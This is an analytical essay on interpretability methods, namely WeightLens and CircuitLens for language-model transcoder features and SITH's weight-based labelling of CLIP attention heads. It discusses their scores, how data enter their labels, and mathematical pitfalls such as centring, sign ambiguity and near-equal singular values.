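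Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared WeightLens with MaxAct\*, an existing method that shows a language model 15 of the 1,000 texts that most activate a feature and asks it to describe the feature. They scored the descriptions on three main measures, all of which use a language model. Clarity is high if texts written to fit the description activate the feature. Responsiveness is high if the feature is more active on existing texts that match the description than on random ones. Purity is high if the feature is active on matching texts and not on others.

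Averaged over the ten Gemma layers tested, WeightLens scored 0.63 for clarity and MaxAct\* scored 0.50. Their responsiveness scores were about equal, at 0.77 and 0.75. WeightLens scored lower on purity, at 0.54 against 0.67, which fits the plotting example, since a token can reliably activate a feature that other things also activate.

WeightLens also leaves many features without a description. It found at least one valid token for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. The rest tend to depend on context and are especially common in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. Activation-based descriptions of these features were also poor, so the low coverage isn't only a weakness of reading weights.

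### CircuitLens and the choice of text

Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed CircuitLens for features that depend on context. It uses text as well as weights. It takes texts in which a feature is active and calculates how much each earlier word contributed to the activation through each attention head. It hides the words that contributed little, and it can mark the words in the model's output that the feature helped to produce. It then groups texts in which the same earlier features and heads activated the feature. A language model describes each group and then combines the descriptions.

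This can reveal a cause that the activating words don't show. One feature in layer 12 was active on words for many different things and people. The words that contributed to its activation through attention were earlier mentions of the same things or people, or words such as "the", "this" and "former". The feature apparently responds to references to something already mentioned.

The grouping also helps with polysemantic features, but it can split a feature too finely. For example, it divided one general colour feature into white clothes and green or black containers, and treated a grey mouse as an outlier.

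Golimblevskaia and colleagues ran CircuitLens on two extracts from the Pile, one with 24 million tokens and one with 2.3 billion. The table shows the average of the researchers' scores for ten layers of Gemma.

| Method | Tokens of text | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct\* | 2.3 billion | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| CircuitLens | 2.3 billion | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| CircuitLens | 24 million | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
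| CircuitLens with WeightLens | 24 million | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

On the same large extract, CircuitLens scored clearly higher than MaxAct\* on clarity. Its scores dropped on the small extract. Adding the tokens from WeightLens recovered about 40% of the lost clarity, but at most a quarter of the lost responsiveness and purity. Golimblevskaia and colleagues conclude that combining the two methods makes descriptions less sensitive to the size and distribution of the dataset.

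The results support the narrower conclusion that information from weights improves descriptions when there is little text. There are no scores for the combination on the large extract, and if WeightLens improved those descriptions by the same amount, the gap between the extracts would be as wide as it was without WeightLens. The extracts also differ in sampling as well as size, since CircuitLens sampled texts from the feature's whole activation range in the small extract and only from the top of that range in the large one.

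Both extracts and the texts used for scoring come from the same collection, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the kind of data changes, as it did between ADE20k and Pascal and between Quora and Wikipedia. Running CircuitLens on legal documents and on chat logs, with and without WeightLens, would show whether using the weights keeps a description from changing with the text.

### Weight-based methods that still need data

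A method is weight-based if it explains weights, and data-free if it labels them without running inputs through the model. WeightLens needs no collection of text to describe a feature, but its last step runs single tokens through the model. The transcoder also learned its features from the model's activations on text. Training it on different text could produce different features, as happened with the two sparse autoencoders for Qwen.

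Weight-based methods can also use data to correct their results. Many connections between transcoder features look strong in the weights but never matter in use, so Ameisen and others (2025) proposed adjusting each connection by how often its two features are active together. Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out that the adjusted connections often differ greatly from the original weights and depend on the dataset used to measure this.

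Parameter decomposition uses data to determine how a network's weights are divided. Two such methods, by Braun and others and by Bushnaq and others (both 2025), write the weights as a sum of parts and train the parts so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. Gentile and colleagues describe both methods as learning data-dependent factorisations.

A matrix that passes on redness and roundness unchanged, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), shows why this requires inputs. It can be split into a part that passes on only redness and a part that passes on only roundness. It can also be split into a part for what the two properties have in common, with two rows of (0.5, 0.5), and a part for their difference, with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Both pairs add up to the same matrix, and all four parts have rank one.

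If the inputs are red or round but never both, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first split needs one part per input and the second needs two. If redness and roundness always occur together in equal amounts, as in (1, 1), the second split needs only one part and the first needs two. The matrix itself gives no reason to prefer either split, and singular value decomposition doesn't single one out, because both singular values are 1.

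When the singular values differ, SVD gives a definite answer without data, but it can mix concepts, as in the example with shirts and tables. A decomposition trained on inputs could separate the two if they usually appeared in different pictures.

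## What a weights-only reading of CLIP leaves out

SITH ranks a head's directions by singular value, which doesn't depend on how often, if ever, a direction occurs in the head's input. Gentile and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that what a writing direction adds to the residual stream also depends on how well the input matches the reading direction and on the attention scores.

### Gain and use

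Let *s* be the sum of the head's input vectors, weighted by attention. The head writes σᵢ(*s* · *u*ᵢ) along the writing direction *v*ᵢ, so the variance of that amount over a set of images is

σᵢ² × Var(*s* · *u*ᵢ)

SITH uses only the first factor. If the inputs vary equally and independently in every direction, the second factor is the same for all pairs, and the writing directions are the outputs' principal components. Reading the top of SITH's list as the head's main function assumes inputs of this kind.

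Suppose a head has a gain of 3 for red and 1 for stripes. If its input never contained red, its output would never vary in redness, but SITH would still rank red first.

CLIP's late heads are probably not that extreme. Basile and colleagues found that these heads need 60 to 62 principal components, on average, to account for 99% of the variance in their outputs on ImageNet. A head has 64 directions, and each one that no image uses lowers the number of possible components by one, so an average head can have no more than about four that ImageNet never uses. The order of the directions is less certain. The first component accounts for about a tenth of the variance, roughly six times an equal share, and this unevenness could come from the gains, the inputs or both. Computing σᵢ² × Var(*s* · *u*ᵢ) on ImageNet and comparing the resulting order with SITH's could settle the matter, but Gentile and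 colleagues report no such comparison.

A weights-only reading ignores how much images use each direction, which is an advantage when the aim is to find out what a head can do. For example, an auditor may want to know whether CLIP represents violence. If the probe dataset contains no violent pictures, the head's outputs won't vary with violence and TextSpan can't list it, but any direction for violence is still in the weights. Gentile and colleagues make the same argument about heads that receive a wrong label because the probe dataset lacks a class of concept. However, training only shapes directions that some training image reaches, so a direction that none of them reached could have a high gain and a readable label by accident.

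A weights-only reading ranks directions without regard to the data, which is a drawback when describing a system in use. If a hospital uses CLIP to sort black-and-white scans, the strongest direction of the colour head may be labelled "red" and have almost no effect on the results. An analyst who started with the strongest directions would then spend time on some that don't matter for those scans.

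### Attention, feed-forward blocks and later layers

W_VO also leaves out the attention pattern, which can matter more than the gain. The Large model has 257 positions, counting the class token. Suppose one patch has a redness of 10, the others have none, and the head's gain for red is 3. If the class token spreads its attention evenly, the head writes 30/257, or about 0.12. If 90% of the attention goes to the red patch, the head writes 27, about 231 times as much.

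No published experiment measures how much of a head's behaviour the attention pattern accounts for, but results by Gandelsman and colleagues give an indication. For 4,276 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects, they calculated how much each patch contributed towards the text for the object's class, and marked the patches above a threshold. The average overlap with the true outlines (mean IoU) was 54.5%. A map of the raw attention weights, which doesn't use W_VO, reached 43.8%. The attention weights therefore locate objects fairly well without W_VO, which can't locate anything by itself because it is the same for every position. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of W_VO, since the better map also uses what each patch contains.

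An analyst can also study part of the attention mechanism without images. The product of the query and key weights determines which kinds of content attend to which others, and Gentile and colleagues plan to extend their analysis to it. That could show, for example, that the class token attends more to faces in a certain head, but it wouldn't give the attention pattern for a particular image.

Omitting the feed-forward blocks matters less, at least for their direct effects, since replacing those effects with averages barely lowered accuracy. But the blocks also help build the vectors that the late heads read, and Gandelsman and colleagues say they didn't study such indirect effects.

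The later layers matter more for heads earlier in the model. Only one feed-forward block follows the last attention block, so the label of a writing direction there covers nearly everything the direction can do. A label in layer 20 can leave out more, because three attention blocks and four feed-forward blocks follow that layer's attention block.

A head also writes to all the patches, using the same W_VO as for the class token. In the last layer this has no effect, because CLIP discards the final patch vectors. In earlier layers it could have a large effect. Gandelsman and colleagues found that the late heads take almost all their useful information from the patches, since removing what the class token contributes to itself barely changed accuracy. For example, the direction in layer 20 with the phrases "two girls" and "comedy duos" could mark patches for the counting head that TextSpan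 found in layer 23. Nobody has tested this link, but if it exists, removing the direction would harm counting more than its direct effect suggests.

SITH's Waterbirds edit changed the weights, so its result includes any effects through later layers. These effects didn't cancel the improvement, but the experiment can't show how large they were. One could measure them by applying the edit while keeping the inputs to all later blocks as they were in the unedited model, then comparing the result with that of the full edit.

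### How data enter the labels

On their project page, Gentile and colleagues describe SITH's first step as "requiring no images, activations, or labels". This is accurate, because the step is a singular value decomposition of the weights. The main paper's broader claim that the interpretations don't depend on any dataset or activations isn't strictly true, because SITH subtracts an average image vector from each direction before labelling it. Computing that average requires running the images of CC12M through CLIP's image encoder.

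In SITH's defense, one average is a much weaker dependence than a full set of activations. SITH uses the same average of 768 numbers for every head, while TextSpan's scores depend on a separate covariance matrix for each head. Each matrix has 2,080 independent numbers, which makes about 133,000 for the 64 heads. The average also doesn't affect which directions SITH finds or their gains.

The choice of photographs used to compute the average can change a direction's label. Suppose the shared space has one coordinate for redness and one for indoor scenes, and a direction is at (0.8, 0.6). If a mixed collection of photographs has an average of (0, 0.3), subtracting it and rescaling to unit length gives (0.94, 0.35), which an analyst might label "red, indoors". If a collection of mostly indoor photographs has an average of (0, 0.6), the same steps give (1, 0), which the analyst might label just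 "red".

Comparing one head with another wouldn't reveal such an effect, because it would push the labels of all 4,096 directions away from the same concept. Repeating the labelling with averages from sketches, satellite images and ordinary photographs would show how many labels change, and it would take little compute because the singular vectors stay the same. Gentile and colleagues report results only for CC12M. My guess is a poor substitute for that test, but I see no reason to expect a single shared vector to cause changes as large as those between ADE20k and Pascal.

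#### The choice of vocabulary

The words are a second source of outside information. Gentile and colleagues rated the four concept pools they compared as follows, where a high safety rating means few unsafe terms.

| Pool | Entries | Level of detail | Safety rating | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextSpan's sentences | 3,498 | Low | High | English |
| SpLiCE | 15,000 | Medium | High | English |
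| WordNet | 153,000 | High | Medium | English |
| ConceptNet | 1.35 million | High | Low | Several |

Gentile and colleagues show ConceptNet's higher fidelity only in a plot of averages over the last four layers, where the highest tick on the fidelity axis is 0.6. At a fidelity of 0.6, the phrases would account for a little over a third of a direction's squared length.

The pools differ in more than size. TextSpan's sentences describe whole scenes, so they fit single properties poorly. The SpLiCE pool contains common words and word pairs and comes from an earlier method for describing CLIP's representations. It leaves out phrases whose cosine similarity to another phrase is above 0.9, so it loses distinctions like the one between "cherry red" and "scarlet red". Changing the pool also changes the average text vector that SITH subtracts, so the comparison mixes the effect of better candidates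 with the effect of different centring.

Gentile and colleagues say that TextSpan's pool and SpLiCE both explicitly filter out unsafe content, but the main text by Gandelsman and colleagues describes no such filter for TextSpan. Its pool may lack unsafe sentences simply because ChatGPT didn't write any when asked for general image descriptions. Either way, the pool has no accurate label for a direction that represents nudity or violence. TextSpan would return the nearest harmless phrases, and a person searching the labels for unsafe content would find nothing.

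An unsuitable vocabulary can therefore hide a concept, just as an unsuitable probe dataset can. The vocabulary is easier to correct, because adding a missing phrase takes one run of the text encoder, while adding a missing kind of picture means finding many examples. But the analyst has to suspect that a phrase is missing before adding it.

The text encoder also brings in data, through the image-text pairs it was trained on. In a colour head of the larger ViT-H/14, one direction has the theme "green, purple", and the first phrase on its list is "lakers and celtics", two basketball teams that play in purple and green. The list for a yellow direction in the Large model includes "yellow press" and "yellow fever", which probably have little in common with yellow things except the word. A label therefore reflects the text encoder's associations as well as the head's weights. This differs from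 the dataset dependence in the ADE20k and Pascal experiment, because the analyst doesn't choose the text encoder's training data.

### Signs, near-ties and right angles

Some of SITH's difficulties come from the mathematics of the decomposition. Reversing both directions of a pair leaves the matrix the same:

σ(−*u*)(−*v*)ᵀ = σ*uv*ᵀ

The software that computes the decomposition can return either *v* or −*v*. For most purposes it doesn't matter which, but COMP allows only positive coefficients, so the two get different phrases. Gentile and colleagues account for this ambiguity when they compare heads before and after fine-tuning, by taking the absolute value of each cosine similarity. But the paper gives no rule for choosing the sign, either in its description of the labelling or in the pseudocode for COMP, though their code may contain one.

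In the Waterbirds experiment, GPT-5-mini received phrases for only one side of each direction, so the edit would have missed any outdoor scenes described by the other side. Setting a singular value to zero also removes both sides of its direction, including the unlabeled one.

Centring makes the problem worse, because SITH subtracts the same image average from the vectors for *v* and −*v*, so they are no longer opposites. In the earlier example with "photograph" and "red", a direction at (0.8, 0.6) and an image average of (0.8, 0) led to the label "red". Subtracting the average from the reversed direction, (−0.8, −0.6), gives (−1.6, −0.6), or (−0.94, −0.35) after rescaling. The result has a similarity of 0.41 to the centred vector for "red" and −0.41 to the one for "photograph", so the reversed direction would also get the label "red", although it points away from redness.

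The example exaggerates the risk because it has only two entries and two concepts, but it suggests a possible explanation for the puzzling pairs in the colour head, which seems to read yellow and write blue. If centring had attached the label "blue" to a direction that points away from blue, the head would be reading yellow and writing something like yellow. Reversing the signs can't explain the pairs, because it reverses both directions and leaves the contrast in place.

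One way to check is to compute *u* · *v* from the weights, since this product stays the same when both signs change. A clearly positive value means the head writes more of what it reads, and a clearly negative value means it writes the opposite. A value near zero would be inconclusive, since a head could read yellow in one form and write it in another. Labelling both *v* and −*v* would be an even simpler precaution, but it would double the number of lists.

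#### Directions with similar gains

When two singular values are equal, any rotation of the two directions within their plane gives an equally valid decomposition. When they are nearly equal, the answer is unique but fragile. Suppose a head passes on redness with a gain of 1.01 and roundness with a gain of 1:

| | Redness out | Roundness out |
|---|---|---|
| Redness in | 1.01 | 0 |
| Roundness in | 0 | 1 |

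The strongest direction is pure redness. Replacing both zeros with 0.01 barely changes how the head behaves, but it turns the strongest direction by 32 degrees, to (0.85, 0.53), a mixture that COMP might label "red ball". With gains of 3 and 1, the same change would turn the direction by only 0.3 degrees.

Close singular values are hard to avoid with 64 directions per head. If the largest were ten times the smallest and the values fell by the same percentage at each step, neighbouring values would differ by less than 4%. The published tables list phrases and coefficients but not singular values, so readers can't tell which labels belong to directions with nearly equal singular values.

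The strong directions barely moved in the fine-tuning experiment. This suggests that most of them were not nearly tied in strength, because even small changes in the weights can turn nearly tied directions a long way. The weaker directions may be less stable. Adding a little random noise to the weights and labelling the directions again would show which labels stay the same.

#### One concept in two directions

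A head's writing directions are always at right angles to each other, even if the concepts it handles are not. As a result, one direction can combine two concepts, as may have happened with shirts and tables, or one concept can be spread over several directions. In the materials head of the last layer, for example, Gentile and colleagues assign the theme "leather" to both the second and third writing directions. The phrases for one include "suede leather", "goatskins" and "soft leather", and those for the other "leatherwork", "leather trades" and "upholstered with leather".

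The two directions are at right angles in the residual stream, but the final projection doesn't preserve angles, so they can end up near the same words in the shared space. They may represent different aspects of leather, such as the material and things made from it. Suppressing leather would require finding both, and perhaps the first direction as well, since its list begins with "leathery skin".

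Using activations doesn't remove this restriction by itself. ResiDual's principal components are also at right angles, and TextSpan removes each chosen direction before looking for the next. A sparse autoencoder has no such restriction and can learn more directions than the space has dimensions, but its dictionary is less stable.

### Why fidelity falls in earlier layers

SITH's labels are least reliable where its approximations are worst. Fidelity and coherence both improve steadily from layer 20 to layer 23. In the last layer, reading directions have slightly lower fidelity than writing directions.

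Gentile and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference between layers. First, earlier layers tend to represent simpler visual features, and ConceptNet may lack suitable words for them because it consists mostly of high-level concepts. Second, applying CLIP's final projection to directions from earlier layers introduces approximation error. Converting the phrases back into the residual stream to measure fidelity probably adds more error.

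The published labels don't fit the first reason very well. The last layer has heads for colours and letters, which are fairly simple visual properties, while a direction in layer 21 represents the beaches of southern California. Simple features may be more common in the first half of the network, but SITH's results cover only the last four layers. Adding words for edges, textures and simple patterns to the pool would directly test whether missing words are the problem. If they are, fidelity should rise more in layer 20 than in layer 23.

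The second reason seems stronger, partly because it also explains the lower fidelity of the reading directions, which describe a layer's input.

The residual stream has 1,024 dimensions and the shared space has 768, so the projection discards 256. Leaving aside layer normalisation, a direction spread evenly over all 1,024 dimensions would keep √(768/1,024), or 87%, of its length, so its fidelity couldn't exceed 0.87, however good the phrases were. Writing directions in the last layer probably lie mostly within the 768 dimensions that survive, because little that the layer writes outside them can affect the output. A head in layer 20 can also use the other 256 to pass information to later blocks.

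Reversing the centring also reduces fidelity somewhat in every layer. SITH rescales a direction to length 1 after subtracting the image average, which loses its original distance from the average. In the example with "photograph" and "red", a set of phrases that matched the centred direction perfectly would have a fidelity of only 0.97 after the average was added back. Gentile and colleagues also leave out the step that would undo the final layer normalisation, because including it gave worse results.

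The late heads take nearly all their useful information from the patches, but CLIP's final projection receives only the class token, and the image test compared each reading direction with the class token's state. A better test of a reading label like "house rooms" would find the patches whose output from the preceding layer best matches the direction, and check whether they show rooms.
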